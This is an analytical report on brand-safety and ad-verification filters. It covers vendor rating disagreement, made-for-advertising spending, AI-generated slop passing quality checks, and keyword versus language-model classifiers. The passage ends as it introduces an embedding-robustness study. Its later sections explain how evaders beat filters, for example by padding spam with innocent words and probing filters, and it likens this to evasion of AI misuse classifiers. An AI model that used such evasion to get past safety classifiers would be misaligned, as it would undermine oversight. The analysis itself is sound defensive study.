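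DoubleVerify blocked the site and promised stricter treatment of other image hosts. It later decided to add page-level reporting, according to Campaign Asia's *DoubleVerify to add URL-level reporting amid CASM controversy*. Integral Ad Science's *IAS unwavering commitment to foster a safe digital advertising ecosystem* says that IAS compared its block lists with five years of the child-protection centre's reports and added the missing sites. IAS also says that it gives its brand-suitability customers page addresses by default, but only for content it has labelled unsafe or unsuitable. These addresses help an advertiser find false alarms but not misses, because a missed page is one that IAS has labelled acceptable.

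### Scoring a site or scoring a page

A vendor can rate a whole site or a single page, so a page without its own rating may get the site's. A wiki with 10,000 harmless pages and ten vile ones may well deserve a good rating, and any vile page that nobody has rated separately would get that rating too.

The MRC, which accredits vendors, makes a slightly different distinction between "property-level" checks, which rely on text and keywords, and "content-level" checks, which must also cover images, video and audio. A check that rates individual pages but reads only their text is therefore still property-level. Such a check has almost nothing to analyze on an image-hosting site, where a page may contain little except a photo.

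In October 2025 the MRC barred accredited vendors from marketing property-level checks, the weaker kind, as "Brand Safety" (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025, *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations*). Vendors may still use the word "suitability", with disclaimers. The MRC gave them six months to comply and said it would then stop accrediting any company that still used "Brand Safety" this way.

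The policy also requires vendors to disclose information relevant to how much their filters miss. They must tell customers that the check does not cover images, video or audio, and report when unrated pages are given their site's rating. They must also disclose how often they revisit pages, how long they keep a rating before it expires, and any known classification errors.

The MRC published a standard for content-level checks in 2018, but few companies had submitted to an audit against it, and by mid-2026 the only exceptions were on YouTube. Google has accreditation for its YouTube controls, including an "advertiser safety error rate" that it discloses, according to the Media Rating Council (2026). Digiday's *‘Brand safety is moving from fear to curiosity’* reports that a smaller vendor, Zefr, was the first outside company to qualify. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Accreditation Status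 Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) lists that approval as covering only English-language YouTube videos. On ordinary websites, DoubleVerify kept its accreditation for property-level checks. The MRC renewed its approval of IAS's measurement systems "excluding Ad verification" and gave no reason for the exclusion.

### Three vendors and the same article

Better coverage would not be enough if vendors disagreed about the pages they had rated. Smith and colleagues, mostly at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, tested whether vendors agreed about news articles. Most news sites have no reason to disguise an article, so any errors there probably have little to do with evasion.

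When a publisher's page code calls a vendor, the reply is visible in a visitor's browser. The researchers looked for such code on the 250 most popular sites in a list of news domains, and an anonymous publisher helped them with four more sites. They collected advertising data from 4,352 articles on 51 sites. DoubleVerify, IAS or Oracle rated 3,219 of those articles, and at least one vendor rated 1,416 of the 3,219 (43.99%) unsafe. The share was 52.14% on general and breaking news sites and 32.67% on sites about a single subject, such as business.

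"Unsafe" is a very broad label here. IAS usually gives no overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS saw even a low risk in any category. IAS had 29 categories, including protests and natural disasters, while DoubleVerify had 17 and Oracle had 10. The 43.99% therefore includes a lot of ordinary news that many advertisers would accept, and it says little about the worst material, below the brand-safety floor. (Whether filters block too much news is a separate problem, which comes up again with keyword matching.)

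Only 672 articles had ratings from more than one vendor. Of the 583 articles rated by exactly two vendors, 22.98% got conflicting ratings. The 41.57% disagreement among all three vendors, mentioned earlier, comes from only 89 articles, all from Forbes. Three vendors have more chances to disagree than two, which makes that figure look much worse. When three vendors split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so 41.57% of articles works out to about 28% of pairs.

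Raw percentages can also make vendors look more consistent than they are. If two vendors each called 95% of pages safe at random, without reading a word, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Smith and colleagues therefore calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how much the ratings would differ if we shuffled them all and reassigned them to the articles at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the vendors agree no more than the shuffled ratings would. The usual advice is to rely on ratings only if alpha is at least 0.8, and to draw even tentative conclusions only above 0.67.

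IAS and DoubleVerify, for example, disagreed on 37.23% of the 94 articles that both had rated. Their alpha of 0.19 implies that shuffled ratings would have disagreed on about 46%, so these two competing services agreed only modestly more often than chance on these articles. Alpha was higher for the other pairs but still below 0.67, at 0.42 for IAS and Oracle and 0.53 for Oracle and DoubleVerify. For all three together it was 0.35.

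Part of this disagreement comes from the vendors' different lists of categories, so Smith and colleagues matched categories that clearly meant the same thing. Most articles have nothing to do with a topic like terrorism, and vendors easily agree on those, so the researchers then looked at cases where at least one vendor had flagged an article. The vendors disagreed in 231 of these 369 cases (62.60%). The table shows the five categories with the most cases for IAS and Oracle.

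| Category | Flagged by IAS, Oracle or both | Flagged by only one | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or military | 63 | 35 | 0.55 |
| Crime | 61 | 37 | 0.50 |
| Hate speech | 31 | 27 | 0.19 |
| Adult content | 23 | 14 | 0.54 |
| Terrorism | 18 | 12 | 0.48 |

When two vendors give opposite answers to the same question, one of them must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Across all eight categories that IAS and Oracle shared, at least one of them raised a flag in 216 cases. Oracle alone flagged 75 of these and IAS alone flagged 66. If every flag was correct, IAS missed 35% of the cases and Oracle missed 31%. If every flag raised by only one company was a false alarm, neither missed anything that the other had correctly flagged. The data are consistent with both possibilities, and they don't show how many articles both companies missed.

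We can still put a lower limit on the total number of errors. If each article has one correct overall rating, then one vendor was wrong on each of the 134 articles where the two vendors disagreed, so at least 11.5% of all the ratings on the 583 articles were wrong. The real figure could be higher, since two vendors can agree on a wrong rating, or lower if "unsafe" legitimately means different things to different vendors, as their category lists suggest. An AI company could calculate the same kind of limit by running two classifiers on the same conversations, but only if both applied the same policy.

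Finding out which company was wrong requires reading the articles, and the researchers read some of them. One article reported that exploding pagers used by Hezbollah had killed nine people and injured 2,750, but DoubleVerify had not flagged it for death and injury. IAS had rated an article about an update for Samsung phones as high risk for drugs. Oracle had labelled a *New Yorker* article about Black identity as crime.

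IAS's ratings were also inconsistent. Of the 179 articles it rated as a risk in at least one of its "Adult" and "Sexual Content" categories, it rated 155 as safe in the other. The researchers examined 36 articles where the gap was widest and found that 12 discussed sexual assault, sex trafficking or rape. An advertiser that avoided only one of the two categories could have had its ads placed beside those articles, even though the publishers had done nothing to hide what they were about.

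## How did the filters' results change as content farms adapted?

We need measurements repeated over several years, not a single comparison of vendors' ratings, to see whether filters get better or worse as farms change their methods. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a trade body for American companies that buy advertising, has tracked the share of its members' ad spending that goes to made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, which exist to show many ads to visitors they have often paid to attract. The share was 15% in 2023, around 0.5% in 2025 and 1.1% in early 2026. In July 2026 a related study found that AI slop scored slightly better than ordinary pages on some of the industry's standard checks.

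There is good evidence that many advertisers cut their spending on MFA sites, but much weaker evidence that content farms then adapted to evade the filters.

### From 15% to half a percent

The 15% comes from the first part of ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), which covered $123 million of spending by 21 advertisers on the open web. MFA sites took a larger share of the 35 billion ad views, 21%, because a thousand ads cost about $2.50 there and $3.80 elsewhere. The average advertiser's ads ran on 44,000 websites.

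ANA then turned the study into a regular benchmark. The first edition found an MFA share of 4%, according to AdExchanger's *The ANA Says Advertisers Are Spending Way Less On MFA* (2024). The 0.4% for early 2025 comes from MediaPost's *Charting Programmatic* (2025), and the later figures come from ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* for the third quarter of 2025 and its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026.

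| Period | MFA share of spending | Advertisers supplying data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | 15% | 21 |
| First benchmark, June 2024 | 4% | 11 |
| Q1 2025 | 0.4% | 23 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.6% | 21 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.5% | 21 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.4% | 35 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.1% | 66 |

Changes in what ANA counted explain only a little of the fall. The 2023 study left out ads on internet-connected televisions, which now account for nearly half of the spending in the benchmark and carry almost no MFA. But without television, the MFA share for the third quarter of 2025 was still only 0.7%. The fall also doesn't seem to come from a narrower list of sites. The 2023 study mentioned some 4,500 MFA sites, while the benchmark now uses DeepSee's list of more than 160,000 domains, and a longer list should increase the amount of MFA spending counted.

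Some advertisers did much worse than the low average. In the third quarter of 2025, one in four spent between 3.3% and 27.4% of their web budgets on MFA sites. A simple average across all 21 advertisers would therefore have been at least 1.9%, so the headline average probably gives more weight to the biggest spenders, who did better.

These advertisers are also unusual because they volunteered for the benchmark, which costs at least $12,000 a year, and managed to get detailed records from their suppliers. Pixalate (2025), a company that sells fraud protection, estimated that MFA sites took 10% of open programmatic web spending worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, when ANA's figure was 0.6%. Pixalate uses its own definition and data, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong, but it does mean we can't treat ANA's figure as the share for the whole web. Farms may have lost much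 of these advertisers' money while keeping other customers.

### Why the share fell

An advertiser can't stop buying ads on a site until it knows it is buying them. A log-level record gives the details of each ad view, such as the site and the price. By matching the buying platform's records with the verification vendor's, an advertiser can see which sites its money went to and whether the ads there were visible. These records were hard to get in 2023. Of the 67 companies that wanted to join ANA's study, 46 dropped out because of legal and other obstacles to obtaining them.

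ANA advised advertisers to rely on inclusion lists, which name the sites where ads may run, because there were too many bad sites to list. ANA (2023) also recommended buying from 75 to 100 trusted sellers that together offer thousands of good websites. Advertisers moved somewhat in this direction, with the median number of sites and apps per advertiser dropping from 53,799 to 28,958 in one quarter of 2025, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* (2025).

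Cutting small sites removes a lot of MFA with little loss of reach. In the third quarter of 2025, none of the spending on the 100 largest publishers in the benchmark went to MFA, compared with 5.6% of the spending on publishers ranked below 3,000. These small publishers received under 6% of all web spending but, by a rough calculation from ANA's figures, about 40% of the MFA spending.

Many advertisers also bought more through private marketplaces, auctions that a seller opens only to invited buyers. MFA sites received 0.41% of spending there and 1.40% in open auctions. Even the open-auction share was less than a tenth of the 2023 figure, so MFA sites' share must have fallen within open auctions too, and the move to private marketplaces can't be the main reason for the overall fall.

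One reason is that exchanges began removing made-for-advertising (MFA) sites. AdExchanger's *MFA Ad Spend Is Increasing. Is AI Slop To Blame?* (2026) reports that Index Exchange started investigating MFA sites in 2022 and claimed to be free of them by 2024. Another exchange, Nexxen, began targeting them in September 2023 using a blocklist from the research firm Jounce Media. Both now work only with publishers they have approved.

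Unlike a blocklist, which admits a site until someone catches it, an approved list excludes every site that nobody has vetted, so cheap replacement domains become much less useful. DeepSee's Rocky Moss told AdExchanger that exchanges typically make new sites wait before they can sell ads, and that many AI slop sites last only 30 or 60 days. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a farm could earn back the price of a replacement domain in a day, but only if it could start selling ads at once. An operator could get around a waiting period by registering domains months in advance, though this takes planning and the exchange might still reject the site.

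An approved list controls who may sell ad space, so nobody has to judge each new page. But if a farm buys a trusted publication, the site stays on the list until somebody reviews it, and Moss is more worried about such purchases than about new slop sites. The list also shuts out honest publishers that nobody has vetted, and the ANA itself warned advertisers to be fair to small and minority-owned sites.

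The fall from 15% is therefore good evidence that restricting sellers works, but not that classifiers got better at recognising worthless pages. An AI company that offers risky capabilities only to vetted customers uses a similar defence. By analogy, it would also need to notice when an approved account changes hands or starts behaving differently.

### The rise in early 2026

The MFA share nearly tripled in one quarter, from 0.4% to 1.1%. (AdExchanger gives 0.6% for the end of 2025, which would make the rise smaller.) ANA suggested that AI slop was partly responsible. The rise is consistent with farms having found a way past the new defences, but there are more ordinary explanations.

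The number of advertisers supplying data rose from 35 to 66 in the same quarter, while total spending grew only from $142 million to $160 million. If the original 35 still spent $142 million and put 0.4% of it into MFA sites, the new advertisers spent the other $18 million, and putting about 6.6% of that into MFA sites would account for the whole rise. That share is high, but at least one existing member had put 27.4% of its web budget into MFA sites only months earlier. If ANA's average gave every advertiser equal weight, the new advertisers would need an average of only about 1.9%. They had also had less time to act on the benchmark's advice.

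Open auctions' share of spending also rose, from 18% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 38% in the first quarter of 2026. At the MFA rates ANA had measured for open and private auctions in 2025, this shift alone would add about 0.2 percentage points to the MFA share of spending. The newcomers may also have caused this shift, so the two explanations may overlap.

DeepSee's list was also growing by more than 1,000 domains a month. When DeepSee adds a site where advertisers were already buying ads, the measured share rises even if their buying hasn't changed.

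It is also unclear whether weaker or stronger performers spent a larger share on MFA. An ANA executive told AdExchanger that the weaker performers spent 2.1% on MFA and the strongest 0.9%, but ANA's table gives 0.8% for the weaker half and 1.1% for the stronger half. The table counts each dollar once, so if nobody could see an MFA ad, the table may record it as "non-viewable" instead of MFA. The weaker half had far more ads that were off-screen or impossible to measure, which could explain part of the conflict.

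ANA could test the main alternative explanation by publishing the MFA share in both quarters for only the 35 earlier advertisers. Fiducia, the company that processes the data, announced the next quarter's results in *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). It gave no MFA share, but reported that a record 45.1% of spending reached ads that were measurable, visible, free of fraud and not on MFA sites.

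### Counting the slop

The July 2026 study looked at AI slop directly. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an advertising-industry body, published it with ANA and Fiducia, using data from the first quarter of 2026 (TAG, 2026). The study defined slop as pages made using AI with little or no human input, originality or value to readers. This excluded, for example, automatic summaries of sports results and articles that a human had edited and added to.

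The researchers measured slop in two ways. DeepSee classified whole domains across $33.97 million of open-web spending and put the slop share at 2.4%. Mobian, a company that uses AI to interpret content, examined pages as they appear to a reader and put it at 1.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.56%. Mobian's analysis covered 233 million page addresses, 4.45 billion ad views and $14.84 million of spending, and included more than 30,000 page evaluations. People checked the pages that the system flagged.

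TAG calls the two results consistent, but DeepSee's 2.4% is well outside the confidence interval for Mobian's estimate. That interval covers only uncertainty within Mobian's method, not differences in method or in the definition of slop. Both methods are also probably biased. If people check only the flagged pages, they can remove false alarms but not find slop the system missed, so Mobian's 1.3% may be too low. Classifying whole domains counts every decent page on a slop site as slop, which could make DeepSee's 2.4% too high, although it also misses slop pages on otherwise good sites.

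The share of spending that went to slop ranged from 0.11% to 13.84% across advertisers. Slop accounted for 3.7% of ad views on unknown domains and effectively none of those on known publishers' sites. This fits the evidence that approved lists work, at least as long as known publishers don't turn into content farms.

The study found that 88% of slop also counted as MFA. AdExchanger explains that most experts look for poor content, a high ratio of ads to content, and heavy reliance on paid traffic before they call a site MFA. A slop site that gets its readers free from search engines or social media may lack paid traffic. According to PPC Land (2026), the 12% of slop that MFA lists miss lacks both the paid traffic and the density of ads that MFA detectors look for. TAG reports that advertisers pay more per verified ad view on this 12% than on clean pages.

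Slop that escapes the MFA lists therefore accounts for between 0.16% and 0.29% of open-web spending (12% of 1.3% and of 2.4%). Even if MFA spending fell earlier because farms switched to AI content and dropped off the lists, they now sell these advertisers far too little slop to replace the 14 percentage points lost. These figures exclude farms that neither of the study's detectors recognised.

TAG describes slop as "on par with" MFA's 1.1%, but the two figures are shares of different totals. The 1.1% is a share of all spending, 47.5% of which went to television. If none of the television spending went to MFA, MFA would be about 2.1% of the rest. Slop that also counts as MFA makes up between 1.1% and 2.1% of open-web spending, so slop may account for more than half of the MFA that these advertisers still buy.

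### Good scores on bad pages

The study's most surprising finding was how well slop did on standard quality checks:

| Measure | Slop | Clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic (bots and fraud) | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Viewability (share of ads that appeared on screen) | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Graded as premium | More than 70% | Not given |
| TrueCPM | $7.08 | $6.15 |

TrueCPM is ANA's measure of the cost of a thousand ads that meet its quality standards:

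TrueCPM = price per thousand ads / share of ads that qualify

In ANA's example, an advertiser pays $5 per thousand ads and 70% of them qualify, so the TrueCPM is $7.14. The usual standards exclude MFA sites, which would rule out most slop, so the study presumably applied the formula differently. At a given price, good scores lower the TrueCPM because more ads qualify. Slop had good scores but a higher TrueCPM, which suggests that buyers paid more for each slop ad, unless slop pages had a larger share of ads that vendors couldn't measure. TAG attributes the higher TrueCPM to the good scores, but the figures don't show that the scores caused the higher price. Slop sites might, for example, have had more readers in countries where ads cost more.

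The differences in invalid traffic and viewability are small, but an advertiser could rely on these checks to avoid slop only if slop pages did much worse on them than other pages. If 2.4% of ads were on slop pages and an advertiser kept only the ads that passed both checks, the share on slop would rise to about 2.5%. The checks look for bots and hidden ads. As PPC Land points out, neither tests whether a person wrote the page.

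People often cite results like these as examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to push it up. An advertiser wants a real person to notice its ad, ideally on a page that helps the brand. That is hard to measure, so the advertiser pays for something that usually goes with it, such as viewability, which requires at least half of the ad to be on screen for at least one second. A publisher can raise its viewability by attracting readers who stay on the page, but a content farm can get the same score by putting the ad where nobody can avoid it. When enough farms do this, the advertiser can learn little about a page from its high score.

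To show that this happened, we would need evidence that the scores were once a better guide and that they became a worse one because farms worked to raise them. There is some evidence for the first part. AdMonsters' *The $20 Billion Efficiency Opportunity for Marketers*, a summary of ANA's 2023 study, links small, obscure sites with 12% lower viewability and twice as much invalid traffic. By 2026, slop, which appears mostly on such sites, scored better than clean pages on both measures. But most obscure sites aren't slop, so these findings don't compare the same kind of site over time. ANA also warned in 2025 that MFA sites can appear to offer higher viewability at a lower cost, so viewability may have been a poor guide to these sites for years.

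The evidence that farms deliberately adapted is an assertion by Mike Zaneis, TAG's chief executive. In an Adweek article excerpted in TAG's July newsletter (TAG, 2026), he argues that MFA sites were detectable because they tried to win as many cheap auctions as possible, whereas slop operators build sites to stay under the thresholds for being flagged. This is plausible and consistent with the higher prices, but the study measured ads and pages, not operators' decisions. An operator could also get high scores without knowing the thresholds. If advertisers pay only for ads that a person could see, an operator who keeps whichever page layout earns the most will tend to keep one with high viewability.

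The study did find one measure that separates slop from clean pages fairly well. About 30% of slop came from sites built on a common template, compared with 1.2% of clean pages. Suppose a filter blocked every templated site. If we apply those rates to ad views and again assume that 2.4% of them are on slop, about 38% of the views it blocked would be on slop (about 25% if the slop share is 1.3%). It would also miss 70% of the slop. Even this limited usefulness might not last, because a farm that lost money to the filter could ask a language model for a different layout for each site.

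### The slop that nobody bought

Slop could also have scored well without any farm changing its behaviour. The study counted only purchased ads, and many advertisers filter out sites with bots or hidden ads before they bid, so slop that failed those filters was mostly missing from the data.

If 900 of 1,000 slop sites send bots to their pages and the filters block all 900, a researcher who studies the ads that advertisers bought will see only the 100 sites with human readers and find almost no bots. Ordinary sites may look worse, because an advertiser might keep buying from a large newspaper with a few bots among its visitors but drop an unknown site with the same problem. The researcher would then find less bot traffic on slop sites than on ordinary ones, even though the filters had stopped 90% of the slop sites and no operator had adapted. This error is called survivorship bias, because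 the sample contains only the sites that survived an earlier selection.

The selection may have been severe. The study covered 11,552 slop domains, while Digiday reported that DeepSee's list of slop had 221,194. If the study drew on that list, only about one slop domain in twenty sold ads to these advertisers. Filters and approved lists may have stopped the rest, but some of those sites may have carried no ads, closed before the study began or sold only to other advertisers.

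The MFA series has a similar gap, because it includes only sites that DeepSee recognises as MFA. The measured share falls by the same amount whether an advertiser stops buying from a farm or keeps buying after the farm has changed enough to get off DeepSee's list. An AI company whose classifier flags fewer conversations each month would not know from that number alone whether fewer people were attempting misuse or more of them were getting past the classifier.

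Buying platforms could help separate adaptation from selection, because they receive requests for the ad slots they decline as well as the ones they buy. If the slop sites they declined had many more bots than the ones they bought from, selection would explain at least part of the low rate of invalid traffic. Researchers looking for adaptation would have to follow individual operators, perhaps through their seller accounts, and check whether sites that had failed a filter later changed and passed it.

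## Do filters that read meaning hold up better than filters that match words?

Checks for bots and hidden ads barely distinguish AI slop from clean pages, partly because they ignore the text. The two main ways to filter by text are lexical detection, which flags pages that contain listed words or patterns, and semantic detection, which flags pages based on a model's judgment of what the text means in context.

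Filters that read meaning are plausibly harder to fool by rewording, since a synonym leaves the meaning intact, but the main studies each test only one kind of filter, so none compares the two against the same evader. The difference may also matter less against content farms, because a page can be worthless without containing any word or meaning that a filter would flag.

### From a word list to a language model

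A keyword list is simple to run. The software checks each word on a page against a list that the advertiser or vendor has written, and the page fails if any word matches. The advertiser can see exactly why a page failed, and a new word takes effect at once. But the software can't distinguish between meanings of the same word, so it treats "shoots" the same way in a football report and a murder report.

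A statistical filter scores text by giving each word a weight. Words common in bad text raise the score, words common in good text lower it, and the filter flags the text if the total passes a threshold. The simplest kind ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score.

One kind of semantic classifier first runs the text through a language model to get an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so a page about heart attacks should end up close to one about myocardial infarction. A much smaller program then scores the embedding:

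score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

probability that the text is harmful = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The z's are the numbers in the embedding. The weights (the w's) and the constant b come from training on texts that people have labelled.

Another method is to ask a large language model directly. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, turned each category of an advertising policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video features alcohol. A single yes put the video in the category. The filter's owner can change the policy by rewriting a question, without collecting new examples.

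The table illustrates how we should expect a word-list filter and a language-model filter to handle three short texts. It doesn't report a test of any product.

| Text | List containing "breast" and "cocaine" | Model asked about sex and drugs |
|---|---|---|
| "New scans find breast cancer earlier." | Flags it | Passes it |
| "Danny has snow for Saturday, sixty a gram." | Passes it | Probably flags it |
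| "This creamy tomato soup is the perfect comfort food for busy weeknights." | Passes it | Passes it |

The word list gets the first two wrong. Adding "snow" to the list would make it flag weather forecasts too. A model that reads the whole sentence can recognize that snow sold by the gram is a drug.

Both filters correctly pass the soup sentence, because it contains no sex or drugs. The same sentence could come from a content farm that generated it along with 10,000 others or from a cook who had made the soup, and neither filter checks who wrote it or why.

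### What word matching costs publishers

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, IAS blocked about 36% of the ads that one brand tried to place on the New York Times website, up from 3% in January. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* cites these figures from BuzzFeed and attributes part of the increase to keywords related to the virus.

Adalytics also collected from public web archives the safety labels that vendors had attached to news articles. Tools owned by Oracle had labelled 21% of the articles from The Economist and 30% of those from The New York Times as unsafe. One article labelled unsafe was about progress in molecular biology, and Adalytics suspects that the software reacted to terms for programmed cell death. The tools also labelled 77% of the articles in The Economist's obituary section as unsafe. They passed all of the magazine's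 cartoons, including one with a Nazi symbol and the words "white power", which suggests that the software didn't examine images.

These labels don't show how many ads each article lost, because advertisers decide whether to act on them. They also don't show whether a word list or a more elaborate model produced each label. IAS objected that Adalytics had mistaken other data for advertisers' keyword lists, but that objection is about lists that seemed to belong to particular brands, not the percentages above.

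Individuals can also lose work because of word lists. Peg, a London company, sold software that scored online creators to help advertisers decide whom to hire. *Influencer management tools* (Bishop, 2021) describes a month of access to the software in 2019. It searched the titles, tags and speech of YouTube videos for "Naughty Words" and coded each word green, orange or red by severity. "Queer" was green, the mildest level, and it counted against Tyler Oakley for a series called "Stories of Queer Resilience". Creators who sued YouTube that year made a similar complaint about words such as "gay" and "trans", though they blamed human reviewers as well as software.

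Peg's scores also didn't reflect who was speaking. A Black creator whose mother rapped a racial slur in a comic music video got a family-friendliness score of 3, and so did a white creator who had used the same slur. Peg advertised its machine learning, so buyers can't assume that a product labeled "AI" takes context into account. Bishop saw the scores but not the code, and did not measure how much income anyone lost.

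Such tools miss coded language too. Bishop writes in Real Life's *The Safety Dance* that they rarely flag parenting influencers who slip references to the QAnon conspiracy theory into captions about protecting children. Such a caption may contain only words that advertisers like.

Nobody knows how much over-blocking costs publishers in total. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that US news publishers lost $2.8 billion in 2019, when they earned $12 billion from digital ads. The estimate comes from CHEQ, a verification vendor with an interest in replacing keyword lists. Any estimate also depends on what happens to the ad space after a block. If the blocked advertiser would have paid $4 per thousand ads and the next bidder pays $3, the publisher loses $1, and counting the full $4 would overstate the loss by $3. Vice Media calculated that its pages about the killing of George Floyd and the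 protests that followed earned 57% less than its other news. That is closer to a direct measurement, but it covers only one company's most sensitive stories.

Replacing word lists with AI has not obviously solved the problem. All three vendors that Smith and colleagues studied claimed to use AI, and Oracle still rated about 33% of articles from general news sites as unsafe. Adalytics had found a similar rate, 30%, at The New York Times several years earlier, although the samples cover different sites and some of the articles really were about violent crime. IAS rated an article about plans for an Arizona highway as a medium risk for adult content, which is harder to defend. Forrester's *The Brand Safety Industry Is [Redacted]* reports that brand-safety software marked TIME's 2023 Person of the Year article about Taylor Swift as unsafe because it contained the word "feminism".

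### Language models against human moderators

The study by Levi and colleagues gives the clearest figures on how well language models apply an advertising policy. All four researchers work for Zefr, the vendor accredited for YouTube videos, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They have released their dataset, so outsiders can check the results.

The study used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, about a third of them in English. It had 500 videos for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which alcohol makers, for example, need to avoid. Professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video and judged that 823 belonged in their category. Six models, none specially trained for the task, then answered the policy questions using each video's title, description, transcript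 and pictures.

The paper reports precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of risky videos that a reviewer catches. It combines them into a single figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can hide very different kinds of error, so the table also gives miss rates and approximate false-positive rates, calculated from the paper's results.

| Reviewer | F1 | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Cost for the test |
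|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moderators | 0.98 | 3% | 2% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 2% | 23% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | 5% | 17% | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 15% | 9% | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 17% | 7% | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.86 | 14% | 16% | $459 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly fewer risky videos than the human moderators, but it wrongly flagged more than ten times as many acceptable ones. These false flags would matter more on a real platform, where far fewer than half of the videos are risky. If 2% were risky, about half of the moderators' flags would be right, compared with about 8% of Gemini's.

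The comparison probably favours the human moderators, because a senior colleague graded them by checking a sample of their decisions, whereas the models had to match labels that the same team produced. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Some of the models' errors resemble those of a word list. Two models flagged a video titled "grass dealer" as drug content, though it was about a lawn-care company. The Gemini models labelled adult content about "sex toys" as children's content, probably because of the word "toys". All six models treated a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. So a model that can use context may still rely on a single word, especially outside English. But all six correctly placed a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter in the death and injury category, which a human reviewer had misclassified.

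Examining pictures accounted for nearly all of Flash-Lite's $27.70 bill, while the text and transcripts cost 38 cents. Without the pictures, its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.86. The full check costs about two cents per video, as much as five typical ads on the open web at the $3.80 per thousand that ANA found in 2023. A vendor could easily afford that for a popular video but not for one that will show only three ads, so cheap models don't remove the problem of unrated pages.

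The study did not include a keyword list for comparison, and its videos were a random sample from each category. It shows that language models can apply a written policy fairly well to ordinary material, but it does not show whether they would do as well against people trying to fool them.

### How vendors look for slop

DoubleVerify and IAS sell detectors for pages like the soup recipe. Because the text breaks no rule, the detectors rely largely on signs of how the page was made and how it earns money.

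DoubleVerify (2024) lists repetitive layouts, leftover chatbot text and placeholder content among its detector's signals. The detector combines software with human review, and it flags a site or subdomain only if most of the content is low-quality AI material with little human oversight. Sites that use AI but maintain reasonable standards are supposed to pass. The detector covered only English when it launched in December 2024. By November 2025, advertisers on more than 30 buying platforms could apply it before bidding, according to DoubleVerify (2025).

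DoubleVerify later extended the product to social media, starting with YouTube. *Introducing DV’s AI SlopStopper for Social, Maximizing Media Quality and Campaign Performance* (2026) notes that the categories follow the company's own definitions, which Google has not reviewed.

Integral Ad Science (IAS) calls slop sites "ad clutter". Its *Pros and Cons of Generative AI for Programmatic Advertisers* lists seven signals of ad clutter. Five are about the ads: how many there are, how much of the page they fill, whether they refresh automatically, how often they refresh, and whether video ads start by themselves. The other two are a templated design and plagiarised or AI-generated content. If the site also buys cheap traffic, IAS's model labels it made-for-advertising.

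Neither vendor gives a miss rate or a false-positive rate for its detector. DoubleVerify concedes that pre-bid tools are "not 100 percent infallible" and depend on the advertiser's settings. IAS reports that visitors from ads on quality sites were 91% more likely to buy something or take another desired action than visitors from ads on cluttered sites. If that is right, the sites IAS flags are worse for advertisers, but the figure doesn't measure how many bad sites IAS misses.

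Filters can match leftover chatbot phrases such as "as an AI language model", but this signal is fragile because a content farm's operator can search for them and delete them before publishing. The signal may still be worth using, because many operators are careless and a real newspaper would rarely print such a phrase by accident.

### Adding innocent words to spam

Email spam is an older example of evaders adapting to better filters. When filters began treating "Viagra" as a word that usually meant spam, spammers wrote "vi@gra". Filters then also began counting words typical of legitimate mail in a message's favor, so spammers added those words to their messages. This works because a statistical filter adds up the weights of all the words, so enough innocent words can outweigh the suspicious ones. The advertisement stays the same, and the reader can ignore the padding.

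In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through. They tested two common types of filter, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because spam already contained many of them. When the spammer made better guesses about which words to add, 150 or fewer were enough. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30.

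The more accurate of the two filters missed 31% less spam on ordinary mail, but it was not clearly safer, because it put much more weight on certain words. Adding the word most useful to a spammer took a typical blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for the other filter. A test on ordinary messages would have shown the higher accuracy but not this weakness.

Lowd and Meek's early results suggested that frequent retraining helped, especially if the filter gave extra weight to recent messages. A filter can also make padding less effective by scoring each passage separately, so that a pleasant paragraph can't cancel out a bad one, but this causes more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless passages, it will flag about 2% of harmless pages with 20 passages each, assuming the errors are independent.

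The fivefold difference between guessing and testing probably matters most for advertising. A content farm can change its pages and see whether its income rises. Income is a slower signal than a spam filter's output, and a less reliable one because it also depends on readers and prices, but over thousands of pages the operator could still learn which changes raise it.

### When the embeddings shift

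A classifier that uses embeddings also adds up weighted numbers, but those numbers come from a language model that a company may replace. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the embeddings change and the classifier stays the same.

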